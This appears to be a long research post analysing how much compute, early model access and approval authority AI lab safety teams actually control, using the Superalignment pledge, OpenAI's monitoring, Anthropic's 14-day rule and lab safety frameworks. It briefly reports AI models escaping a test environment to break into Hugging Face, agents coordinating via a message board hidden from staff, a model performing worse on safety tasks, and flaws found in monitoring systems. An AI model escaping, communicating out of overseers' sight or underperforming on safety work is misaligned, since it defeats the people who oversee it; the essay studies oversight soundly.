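Shah thought the exact percentage was not very important, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the compute. The larger objection was that almost all useful work disrupts someone else's workflow. Shah allowed a partial exception for monitoring that checks the logs of internal AI use afterwards, especially if the company also gets analyses that it wants. Another commenter pointed out that a company might stop its teams from sharing information. Even with more compute, the ten would then have to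 ask people on each risky project to do the checking for them.

Shlegeris proposed preparing in advance for a small compute budget. Researchers could develop safety techniques that need little compute, and people outside the company could do work that the ten people inside could bring in. A team can therefore use more research than its own compute produces, as long as someone outside has compute and the company lets the results in.

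### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the problem and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

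The plan needed a lot of compute because the team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, that could help align more powerful systems. The team was small, with about 25 people remaining at the end, so on paper it resembled Team A.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of compute it was promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team got far less than 20%, and that its compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests.

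Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Neither responded to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute prevented its more ambitious projects.

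Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. These are the last three readings in the table of chip-years. But all the sources agreed that the team never had close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

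A 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1–2% of the company's compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means 1–2% of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, it is too low for every reading in the table except the one that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year. Even if OpenAI's compute had doubled since the pledge, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4% of the old one, still less than 5%.

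The team did not last long enough to test the fourth-year reading. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned within days, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and described an approach that relied heavily on testing models under development. The parts of the reply that Kahn quotes do not address the compute.

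This account should be treated with some caution. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people on a disappointed team may remember its refused requests better than its successful ones. The sources also disagreed about the timing. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its compute. Leike's public statement, Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's figure all support the central point that the team got far less than 20%.

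The wording of the pledge also made it easy for OpenAI to keep. The company promised the compute to "this effort", so work by other teams could count, and it based the amount on the compute it had secured as of July 2023. Under the fourth and fifth readings, the pledge amounts to 20,000 chip-years in total in the invented lab that doubles its chips every year. That lab could give the team nothing for three years, even if the team needed chips in the first, and then meet the whole pledge with 2.5% of its compute in the fourth year.

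A pledge of future compute does not give a team control of it. The Superalignment team had a public promise of compute and a co-founder in charge, but executives decided each quarter how many chips it got and could refuse requests for more during the quarter. By the definition used here, the team controlled only the chips it had for the current quarter.

### OpenAI's shift toward safety in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI again announced more resources for safety, this time after models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. During the slowdown that followed, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had moved a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View, a technology newsletter.

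"Significant" doesn't specify a share of compute, and the two uses of that compute have quite different effects. In the invented lab, giving the safety team control of five more percentage points of research compute would be worth as much as adding 285 safety researchers at the October level of agent use. Spending the same five points on monitoring that the lab requires would add nothing to the research that the team directs.

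OpenAI also gave safety work priority when it began moving its research into more secure computing environments after the incident. A significant number of jobs had to stop until they had moved, and OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safety and alignment work would move first. Moving first can help a team even if it gets no more chips, since a large allocation is of little use while the team's jobs are on hold. The advantage lasts only until everyone else has moved.

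OpenAI has published more detail about how it reassigned chips when it restricted its new Astra models. On 7 August the company found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips used for AI) assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the GPUs in the jobs OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2%.

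So most of the compute that the restriction freed went to training and experiments on other models. The figures are grouped by model, not purpose, so some of the extra work may have been safety research. But OpenAI expects restricted compute to flow to other uses within its research, and reports that researchers described redirecting it this way. Slowing capabilities research on one model does not give a safety team more compute unless the lab also decides to allocate it to the team.

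Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs in Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs that tested new safety and security measures. These runs used compute for safety, possibly a lot of it, but that doesn't show that a safety team chose the work, because security engineers and the teams that want to resume training also test whether a research environment is secure.

### Why required monitoring does not count

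The largest published figure for OpenAI's safety compute in 2026 is the company's estimate that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. This is easy to confuse with the Superalignment pledge, which was also 20% but of a different total and for a different purpose.

The system's detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it contacts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

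OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since August, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The compute overhead varies a good deal between jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, so it pays for the chips itself.

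The share of the lab's research compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much inference the rule covers. If the invented lab spends $2 billion of its $5 billion research compute budget on inference that it has to monitor, monitoring costs 20% of that $2 billion, which is $400 million, or 8% of research compute. If the rule covers only $500 million of inference, monitoring costs $100 million, or 2%. The 20% doesn't apply to the compute that updates a model's weights during training, because that isn't inference.

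A safety team can't direct the monitoring compute, even if it helped design the system. The rule fixes what the chips do, and the amount of compute depends on how much monitored work other teams run. To use half of it for its honesty study, the safety team would have to leave half of the risky runs unwatched or persuade the lab to change the rule.

Counting monitoring as part of the team's share can make the team look much stronger than it is. Suppose the lab spends $400 million on required monitoring and lets a safety team of 100 people direct another $100 million. The lab can then report that 10% of its research compute goes to safety, although the team controls only 2%. At the October level of agent use, that 2% gives safety 3.2% of the lab's research workdays, whereas a 10% share under the team's control would give it 10%. If other teams then increase their monitored inference by half,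 reported safety compute rises from 10% to 14%, but the safety team has no more compute for research than before.

Required monitoring may reduce risk more than many research projects would, and the alerts can give a safety team information and a reason to stop a run. This improves the lab's safety and perhaps the team's decision influence, but it doesn't increase the team's research influence.

Monitoring counts toward a team's share of compute if the team chooses to run it, even if the detectors and chips are the same as in monitoring it did not choose. Greenblatt suggested that ten employees could get more compute by monitoring their company's internal use of AI. That compute would count toward the team's share because the team would have picked the project itself and could later have dropped it for a better one.

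A more practical test of the safety team's control over compute is whether it keeps what it saves. If the team finds a way to monitor equally well at half the cost, the hypothetical lab saves $200 million a year. Under an ordinary budget, that money goes back to the executives who divide the compute, and capabilities teams may get most of it. If the safety team kept the savings, its share of research compute would rise from 2% to 6%, and the team would have a good reason to make monitoring cheaper.

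## First use of the strongest internal models

So far the three invented teams have all run the same model as everyone else in the lab. In practice some staff may get a new model before others, and a team gets more done with the same compute when it runs a better model.

A new model matters to a safety team because the team uses it to write code and read results, and because the team is trying to understand the model's own behaviour. An older model may not have the same faults. A team limited to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could not have found the gap between safety and capabilities tasks that appeared in GPT-6 Astra.

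The best evidence on a model's value as a tool is still METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. In October, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model raised their productivity about twice as much as staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because staff had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

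### Queries, fine-tuning, weights and checkpoints

A lab can give a team access to a model in several ways, and each allows different safety work.

A team with query access can send the model prompts and read its answers, which is enough to measure how often the model lies on a fixed set of questions, search for prompts that make it misbehave, and run it as an agent. The results depend on which version the team queries. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public while trusted organisations had Claude Mythos, the same model without safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A team that tests hacking ability on the public version may learn more about the safeguards than about the model. Queries also show only outward behaviour, which may be better than usual if the model recognises a test.

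Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. If a model fails at a dangerous task, a safety team can fine-tune it to find out whether it really lacks the ability, since a little training may bring out a skill that prompts did not. The team can also train a flaw into a copy of the model, such as lying about one topic, to see whether the team's tests catch it. A lab can allow this without handing over the model by running the training itself on examples the team submits.

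The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has the model. A team with the weights can record the model's internal activity while it answers, train a detector to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, and alter the activity to see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody could have built the detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system just by querying the model. Weights are also what a thief would most want to steal, so a lab has a good reason to restrict access to them, even for its own safety staff.

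Checkpoints are copies of the model that the lab saves during training. By comparing them, a team can see when a behaviour first appeared and narrow down what caused it. OpenAI's finding that Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning depends on this kind of comparison. With checkpoints, a team can also find a problem halfway through a run and ask for a change before the lab uses the remaining compute. A team that sees only the finished model has to ask for a repair or a delay.

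All four kinds of access need compute to be useful. Queries take inference compute, and fine-tuning takes experiment compute. A team with the weights of a very large model but few chips may not even be able to load it.

### How far internal models run ahead

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 covered several models that the public had never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

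METR plotted the scores of internal models by the date most Anthropic employees could use them. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) uses that chart to calculate the gap between internal and public capabilities for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on an index called AECI.

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. Both use item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

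1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results, and the index reports C in points. A 5-point gap is therefore a difference in estimated capability and doesn't mean the internal model answers 5% more questions correctly.

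Epoch's public index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's version includes non-public benchmarks, as Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3*. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results connect the internal data to the public data (hugobowne describes the construction in *Epoch AI*).

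Five points on this index may overstate what a newer model adds to safety research, much of which is hard to check. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

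The time a 5-point gap represents depends on how fast models are improving. If they gained 15 points a year (an invented rate), the gap would be four months of progress. At 30 points a year, it would be two months. The average also hides large swings. If a lab gives its staff a model 10 points better than its best public one, releases it after three months, and has nothing newer for another three, the gap is 10 points for the first three months and zero for the next three, which averages to 5.

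Accounting for the period when the public had no access to Fable 5 raises Brinton's figure to 5.4 points. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended access for everyone on 12 June, after the US government banned non-citizens from using it. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety.

The calculation compares Anthropic staff's access with the public's, but the argument about a safety team's influence depends on who gets a model first inside the lab. When most employees get a model, the safety team may have had it for weeks or may be getting it at the same time. The gap does show that safety researchers outside the lab are at a disadvantage. Shlegeris hoped that outsiders could do work that ten worried employees would then bring into the lab, but those outsiders would usually be using a weaker model and studying one that the lab had already replaced.

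Early access also changes what people know about the pace of progress. Adding recent internal models to the public ones raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Staff who can use the internal models have better evidence when they warn colleagues that their safeguards may soon be out of date.

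### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a rule that gives safety work a short period of first use. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to develop later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

The restriction depends on the purpose of the work, so safety research, tests of the new model and efforts to secure the company's systems can start at once. Ordinary office work seems to be exempt too. During the 14 days, a capabilities researcher can still use the new model for exempt work, but must use older models for research on its successors.

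Amodei presented the rule as a speed limit on AI that improves itself, arguing that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The head start for safety is a side effect, and the rule does not give the safety team any more chips. The delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

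The company is adopting the rule as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the commitment "non-negligible" and expects it to be good practice for longer waits. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of keeping the rule in force throughout a period of very rapid AI progress. In their median forecast, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The forecasts are highly uncertain and measure delays to capabilities rather than gains in safety research.

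A rule that counts from the end of training also has to account for checkpoints. Brinton's period ends in late September with Model 4, whose training finished in September or October, so staff may have been using a checkpoint before training finished. If capabilities researchers could use a nearly finished checkpoint until the last day of training, the 14 days would limit their access much less than it seems.

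### What two weeks of sole use are worth

Suppose a new model makes each unit of compute 1.5 times as productive, and for 14 days only the safety team may use it for research. Team A has 310 agent-workdays a day with the old model. The new model raises that to 465, a gain of 155 a day, or 2,170 over the two weeks. Teams B and C have the same compute, 31 agent-workdays a day each, so each gains 15.5 a day, or 217 in total, even though Team B has ten times as many people as Team C.

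In general, if the new model is g times as productive and the team has it to itself for d days, the gain in workdays is

(g − 1) × d × s × r × H

where s is the team's share of compute, and r and H are as before. Because s multiplies everything else, a team with no compute gains nothing from a head start of any length. Team C would need sole use of the model for 140 days to gain what Team A gains in 14.

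A head start gives a small team rather little compared with a larger share of compute. One extra percentage point of the lab's research compute would give Team C another 31 agent-workdays a day with the old model, which would match the gain from the whole head start in a week. Even if the lab produced six such models a year, Team C would gain about 1,300 agent-workdays from the head starts, compared with about 11,300 from keeping the extra point all year.

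Safety's share of the lab's research workdays rises if the safety team gets the new model first and falls if other teams get it first. The table shows this share at the August level of agent use, by which teams have the model.

| Who can use the new model for research | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Only the safety team | 11.2% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Everyone | 8.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
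| Everyone except the safety team | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Team A's share is nearly twice as large in the second row as in the last. A lab could end up in the situation described in the last row without meaning to slight its safety team, for example by letting the people who trained a model use it while everyone else waits for a security review.

The factor of 1.5 equates a better model with more copies of the old one. If the new model can do something that no number of old ones could, even Team C's 31 agent-workdays might produce a previously impossible result, although compute still limits how often the team can try.

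### Objections to relying on a head start

Anthropic itself decides which projects aim to develop later models, and some are hard to classify. Suppose researchers use the new model to fix a training method that rewards false reports of success. The fix makes later models more honest and also better at their jobs, since an agent that isn't rewarded for faking a result has more reason to produce a real one. A lab in a hurry could classify this project as safety work and start it on the first day.

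Other teams could cancel the safety team's head start by moving a small share of their work to the new model under a safety label. When Team A is the safety team, the rest of the invented lab has 2,790 agent-workdays a day. If other teams moved 11% of those, they would gain as many workdays as Team A. With Team C as the safety team, 1% would be enough.

Outside evaluators could check the labels by comparing logs of how staff used the new model with each project's stated purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who work in the lab with roughly the access of an employee. Zvi doubts that labs are giving evaluators all the access they promised, because the labs have intellectual property to hide. Without full access, an evaluator would have trouble telling whether a label was honest.

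Safety findings can also speed up capabilities research. METR's assessment was meant to inform the public about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the evidence might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat. Similarly, if a lab's safety team spends two weeks finding out which tasks a new model does well and how it fails, the capabilities teams could then start from those findings.

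A safety team's findings can help capabilities teams, some more than others. A test that reveals deception helps less than a method that makes the model follow instructions reliably. The safety team could withhold some results for a while, but the lab can't act on a fault it doesn't know about. Whatever the safety team shares, capabilities work that needs the new model itself still has to wait until capabilities teams get access.

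Two weeks is short, especially if a team has to learn how to use the model first. If setup takes four days, Team A's gain falls from 2,170 workdays to 1,550 and Team C's from 217 to 155. Some questions also take much longer than two weeks to answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for instance, took eleven weeks.

Other problems take less time to find. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee tested some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They tested monitoring systems rather than a new model, but they suggest that one or two capable people can find something important in not much more than two weeks. A safety team doesn't have to understand a model fully in that time to find a good reason to hold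 it back. Showing that a model has no serious faults would take far longer, so failing to find any in two weeks is poor evidence that the model is safe.

Early users rely on the model people have studied least. I find this the hardest objection to answer if the team wants the new model mainly as a tool.

When a lab first uses its strongest internal model, the model's faults are mostly unknown and its safeguards may not yet be in place. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often run models internally without safeguards.

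A hidden fault could cancel the gain. If the new model is generally 1.5 times as productive as the old one, but the fault cuts its output on safety tasks to 63% of what it would otherwise be, as in the example based on GPT-6 Astra, the safety team would get about 6% less done than with the old model (1.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.94). The team would meanwhile believe it was getting 50% more done.

The team can protect itself by having agents running the old model write the tests and read the results, while the new model only answers the questions. The team then gives up the extra 2,170 or 217 workdays but still gets to study the new model two weeks early.

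### Using only public models

Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development, which is almost the opposite of a head start. Brinton argues that the gap between internal and public models makes AI development less transparent and intensifies the race between labs. The rule would be clear, would do little damage to the labs' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China. Brinton accepts that the rule would not be enough on its own to control the pace of AI development.

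One advantage is that nobody would have to sort projects into safety and capabilities, since the rule would cover both. However, a safety team could not use a new model in its research until the public had it too. An exception for safety research would make the rule a longer version of Anthropic's. With 90 days between the end of training and release, Team A would then gain 13,950 workdays from sole use and Team C 1,395, but someone would again have to decide which projects count as safety.

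The proposal also assumes that a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for a lab's research, but the dangers can differ. The US government restricted Fable 5 because a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, let users search for software vulnerabilities. The risk of misuse by strangers is little evidence about whether Anthropic's staff could safely use the model to write training code. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would presumably have had to stop using Fable 5 for research until the public got it back.

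Labs would also have a new reason to release models early, because every week of delay would hold up their own research. But a veto over releases would become much more powerful. Team C can currently keep a model from the public while the rest of the lab uses it to build the next one. Under Brinton's rule, the veto would also keep the model out of the lab's research.

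## Authority over training, internal use and release

The influence Team C gets from its veto depends on who else has a say in a release and on what the team knows about the model when it has to decide. A lab can also give its safety team a weaker power than a veto, or a say earlier, when the lab starts to train a model or first lets staff use it.

### Dividing up a decision

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), divided decisions in organisations into four steps: proposing an action, approving it, carrying it out, and checking how it went and rewarding or penalising the people responsible. They argued that the people who propose and carry out a decision should not also approve and check it, unless they bear most of its financial consequences. Otherwise, a manager spending shareholders' money could approve a bad project and bear little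 of the loss.

Capabilities staff at a lab are in a similar position, because they gain from a successful release while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Moving approval up to executives only partly solves this, because executives usually own shares and gain from a fast release too.

The table shows one way a lab might divide three decisions.

| | Starting a training run | Using a model inside the lab | Releasing it |
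|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A research lead asks for chips and a start date | The team that trained the model asks to open it to colleagues | A product team sets a launch date |
| Approve | Executives commit the chips | Executives decide which staff and agents may use it, and for what | Executives accept the remaining risk |
| Carry out | Engineers start the run and can stop it | Engineers grant access | Engineers put the model on public servers |
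| Check | Staff watch for bad behaviour during the run | Staff read logs of what the agents did | Staff track misuse and complaints |

A safety team could hold any of these rights. Arguments about vetoes are mostly about release decisions, which come last, when the lab loses most from a refusal. If a training run would use 50,000 chips for 60 days, refusing it at the start frees 3 million chip-days for other work. If the team refuses the release instead, the lab has already used those chip-days and can't sell the model. The model also exists by then, so staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. The lab loses less from an early refusal, but the team has less evidence for it because the model can't be tested yet.

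The right to carry out a decision matters most in an emergency. A safety engineer who can stop a run at three in the morning can prevent the next few hours of damage, even if an executive restarts it at nine.

A safety team's power to approve releases can vary in strength. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday and Team C hasn't had time to test it. If the team can only advise, it can tell executives that it doesn't know whether the model is safe, but they can release it anyway. If the lab requires the team's sign-off, the model waits until the team agrees. If the team has a veto, the model goes out on Friday unless the team objects, so it must either object without evidence or allow the release. If the team has a right of appeal, it can ask the board to overrule the executives, but the directors will probably want to know what is wrong with the model.

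Sign-off and a veto give a safety team the same power when it knows the facts. When it doesn't, a sign-off requirement still makes the lab wait for the team's approval, while a veto lets the lab proceed unless the team objects.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models what happens when a boss has the right to decide but knows less than a subordinate. The two face several projects that look alike at first, and some are so bad for both that neither wants to choose at random. Each can investigate, but doing so takes effort. If the boss learns the facts, the boss picks the project that is best for the boss. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate recommends a favourite and the boss accepts it, because that is better than guessing. If neither learns them, they do nothing.

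Here the boss can be a lab's safety officer and the subordinate its capabilities staff. Write E for the chance that the officer learns the facts independently, and e for the chance that the staff learn them. The officer gains B from the option that suits the officer best, and the staff gain b from the one that suits them best. The officer can expect only a fraction m of B when the staff get their way, and the staff can expect a fraction n of b when the officer does. C(E) and c(e) are the costs of investigating. The expected payoffs are then

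Officer: E × B + (1 − E) × e × m × B − C(E)

Staff: E × n × b + (1 − E) × e × b − c(e)

The officer has formal authority in every case but real authority only in a fraction E of them. In a further (1 − E) × e, the staff in effect decide. If the lab gives formal authority to the staff instead, the payoffs become

Officer: e × m × B + (1 − e) × E × B − C(E)

Staff: e × b + (1 − e) × E × n × b − c(e)

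Without formal authority, the officer gets to choose only when the officer knows the facts and the staff don't. Suppose the staff learn the facts 80% of the time and the officer, independently, 20%. The officer's choice then prevails in 20% of cases with formal authority and 4% without it. If more compute for testing raises the officer's 20% to 60%, the officer's choice prevails in 60% of cases with formal authority, a gain of 40 percentage points, and in 12% without it, a gain of eight.

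A veto is a narrower power than the boss has in this model, since the officer can stop a release but can't choose a different one. Suppose a lab's staff propose 100 releases, and 20 of the models have a fault serious enough that an informed officer would refuse. An officer who learns the facts independently in 20% of cases finds four of the 20 faults. In the other 80%, the officer relies on reports from the capabilities staff. If they report half of the remaining 16 faults, the officer stops 12 models and eight faulty ones are released. If they report none, 16 are released, although the officer had the power to block them all.

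Compute raises the officer's chance of learning the facts. Suppose each batch of tests has an independent 20% chance of revealing them. After j batches, the officer's chance of having learned them, E, is 1 − 0.8^j.

| Batches of tests per model | Chance that the officer learns the facts | Faulty models stopped, out of 20, if staff report nothing | Faulty models stopped, out of 20, if staff report half |
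|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 49% | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 67% | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 89% | 18 | 19 |

An officer with a veto but no compute stops no faulty models if the staff report nothing. An officer who can run ten batches but only advise, and whose advice executives follow half the time, stops about nine, slightly fewer than an officer with a veto and three batches. In this example, compute and authority are each much less useful without the other, although they are separate sources of influence in the five-step argument.

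The table probably overstates the value of compute. Real batches of tests aren't independent, because a method that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. The officer also needs access to the model's logs and checkpoints, and people who can think of a different test.

An officer who lacks information could refuse everything that nobody has shown to be safe. With one batch of tests per model, that would stop all 20 faulty models and also 64 of the 80 sound ones, which no company would tolerate for long. But the threat of refusal gives capabilities staff a reason to share what they know, and required sign-off makes the threat credible because the officer only has to withhold approval. Requiring sign-off can therefore increase the share of faults that staff report, and it uses no compute.

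Aghion and Tirole also found that the staff investigate less when the officer checks closely and so decides more often. The staff investigate until the gain from doing so, (1 − E) × b, equals the extra effort of learning a little more. If their total effort, in the same units as b, is b × e²/2, they choose e = 1 − E. When the officer learns the facts 20% of the time, the staff learn them 80% of the time, and at least one of the two knows them in 84% of cases. If the officer's figure rises to 60%, the staff's falls to 40%, and at least one knows the facts in only 76% of cases. Ignoring the resources the tests use, the officer still gains from this change if m is below about 0.83, but does better at 20% if the two sides agree more than that.

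This effect may be small in an AI lab, because capabilities staff have to study a model's faults to improve it, whether or not anyone checks their work. It is still a reason for a safety officer to test a few important decisions thoroughly rather than second-guess every experiment.

Sometimes neither the safety team nor the rest of the lab knows there is anything to stop. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) recounts what OpenAI staff told a security conference in August about the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed, so whoever had the authority to stop them saw no reason to use it. OpenAI has said that it was already monitoring its highest-risk work, so part of the failure was in choosing what to monitor.

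### Who approves what at three labs

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The safety team doesn't have even this right to advise as a team, though some of its leaders may sit in the group.

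OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, the committee learns about each major release from briefings by the company's leadership. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors have formal authority, but the people who brief them may have much of the real authority.

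This version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company said it would revise the framework. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The April 2025 revision loosened the rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model.

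OpenAI also changed who supplies the information. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary of press coverage in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). After such a change, the Safety Advisory Group could learn less even if it keeps all its rights, or more if the groups that took over the work are closer to the models.

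Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which its internal experts draft. The chief executive and the officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow.

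Read literally, this gives the officer required sign-off, since the two have to decide together. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. It also gives the right to one person, who might not be from the safety team.

The chief executive and the officer report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission, usually after they have made it. The board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* treats this as a special case, although it could become common in a close race. The Trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, and it has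 to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's staff have a limited route to the board. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it has to notify the board promptly. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous but within the rules can't use this route. At least 200 employees get the full Risk Report and can object to it, but the chief executive and the officer don't have to agree with them.

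The officer also now has a weaker rule to rely on. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. An officer who wanted to stop a run would therefore more often have to argue that stopping is wise, because the policy would require it less often.

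The policy tracker ConductAtlas paraphrases Google DeepMind's approval rule as requiring "the appropriate corporate governance body" to review the safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only if that body approves. This required approval is stronger than the advice OpenAI's group gives. But the phrase doesn't identify the body's members, so outsiders can't judge how independent it is of the people who want the release. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a governance section, which the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

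None of the three labs' published rules gives a safety team, as a team, a veto that management can't overrule. Team C in the invented lab has a stronger position than any safety team these companies have described.

### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra releases

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was the first time it had halted any part of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini. The company has not said who made the decision. The newsletter AI Builders Digest (2026) reported that Altman announced the pause in a post, which suggests that the decision went to the top of the company.

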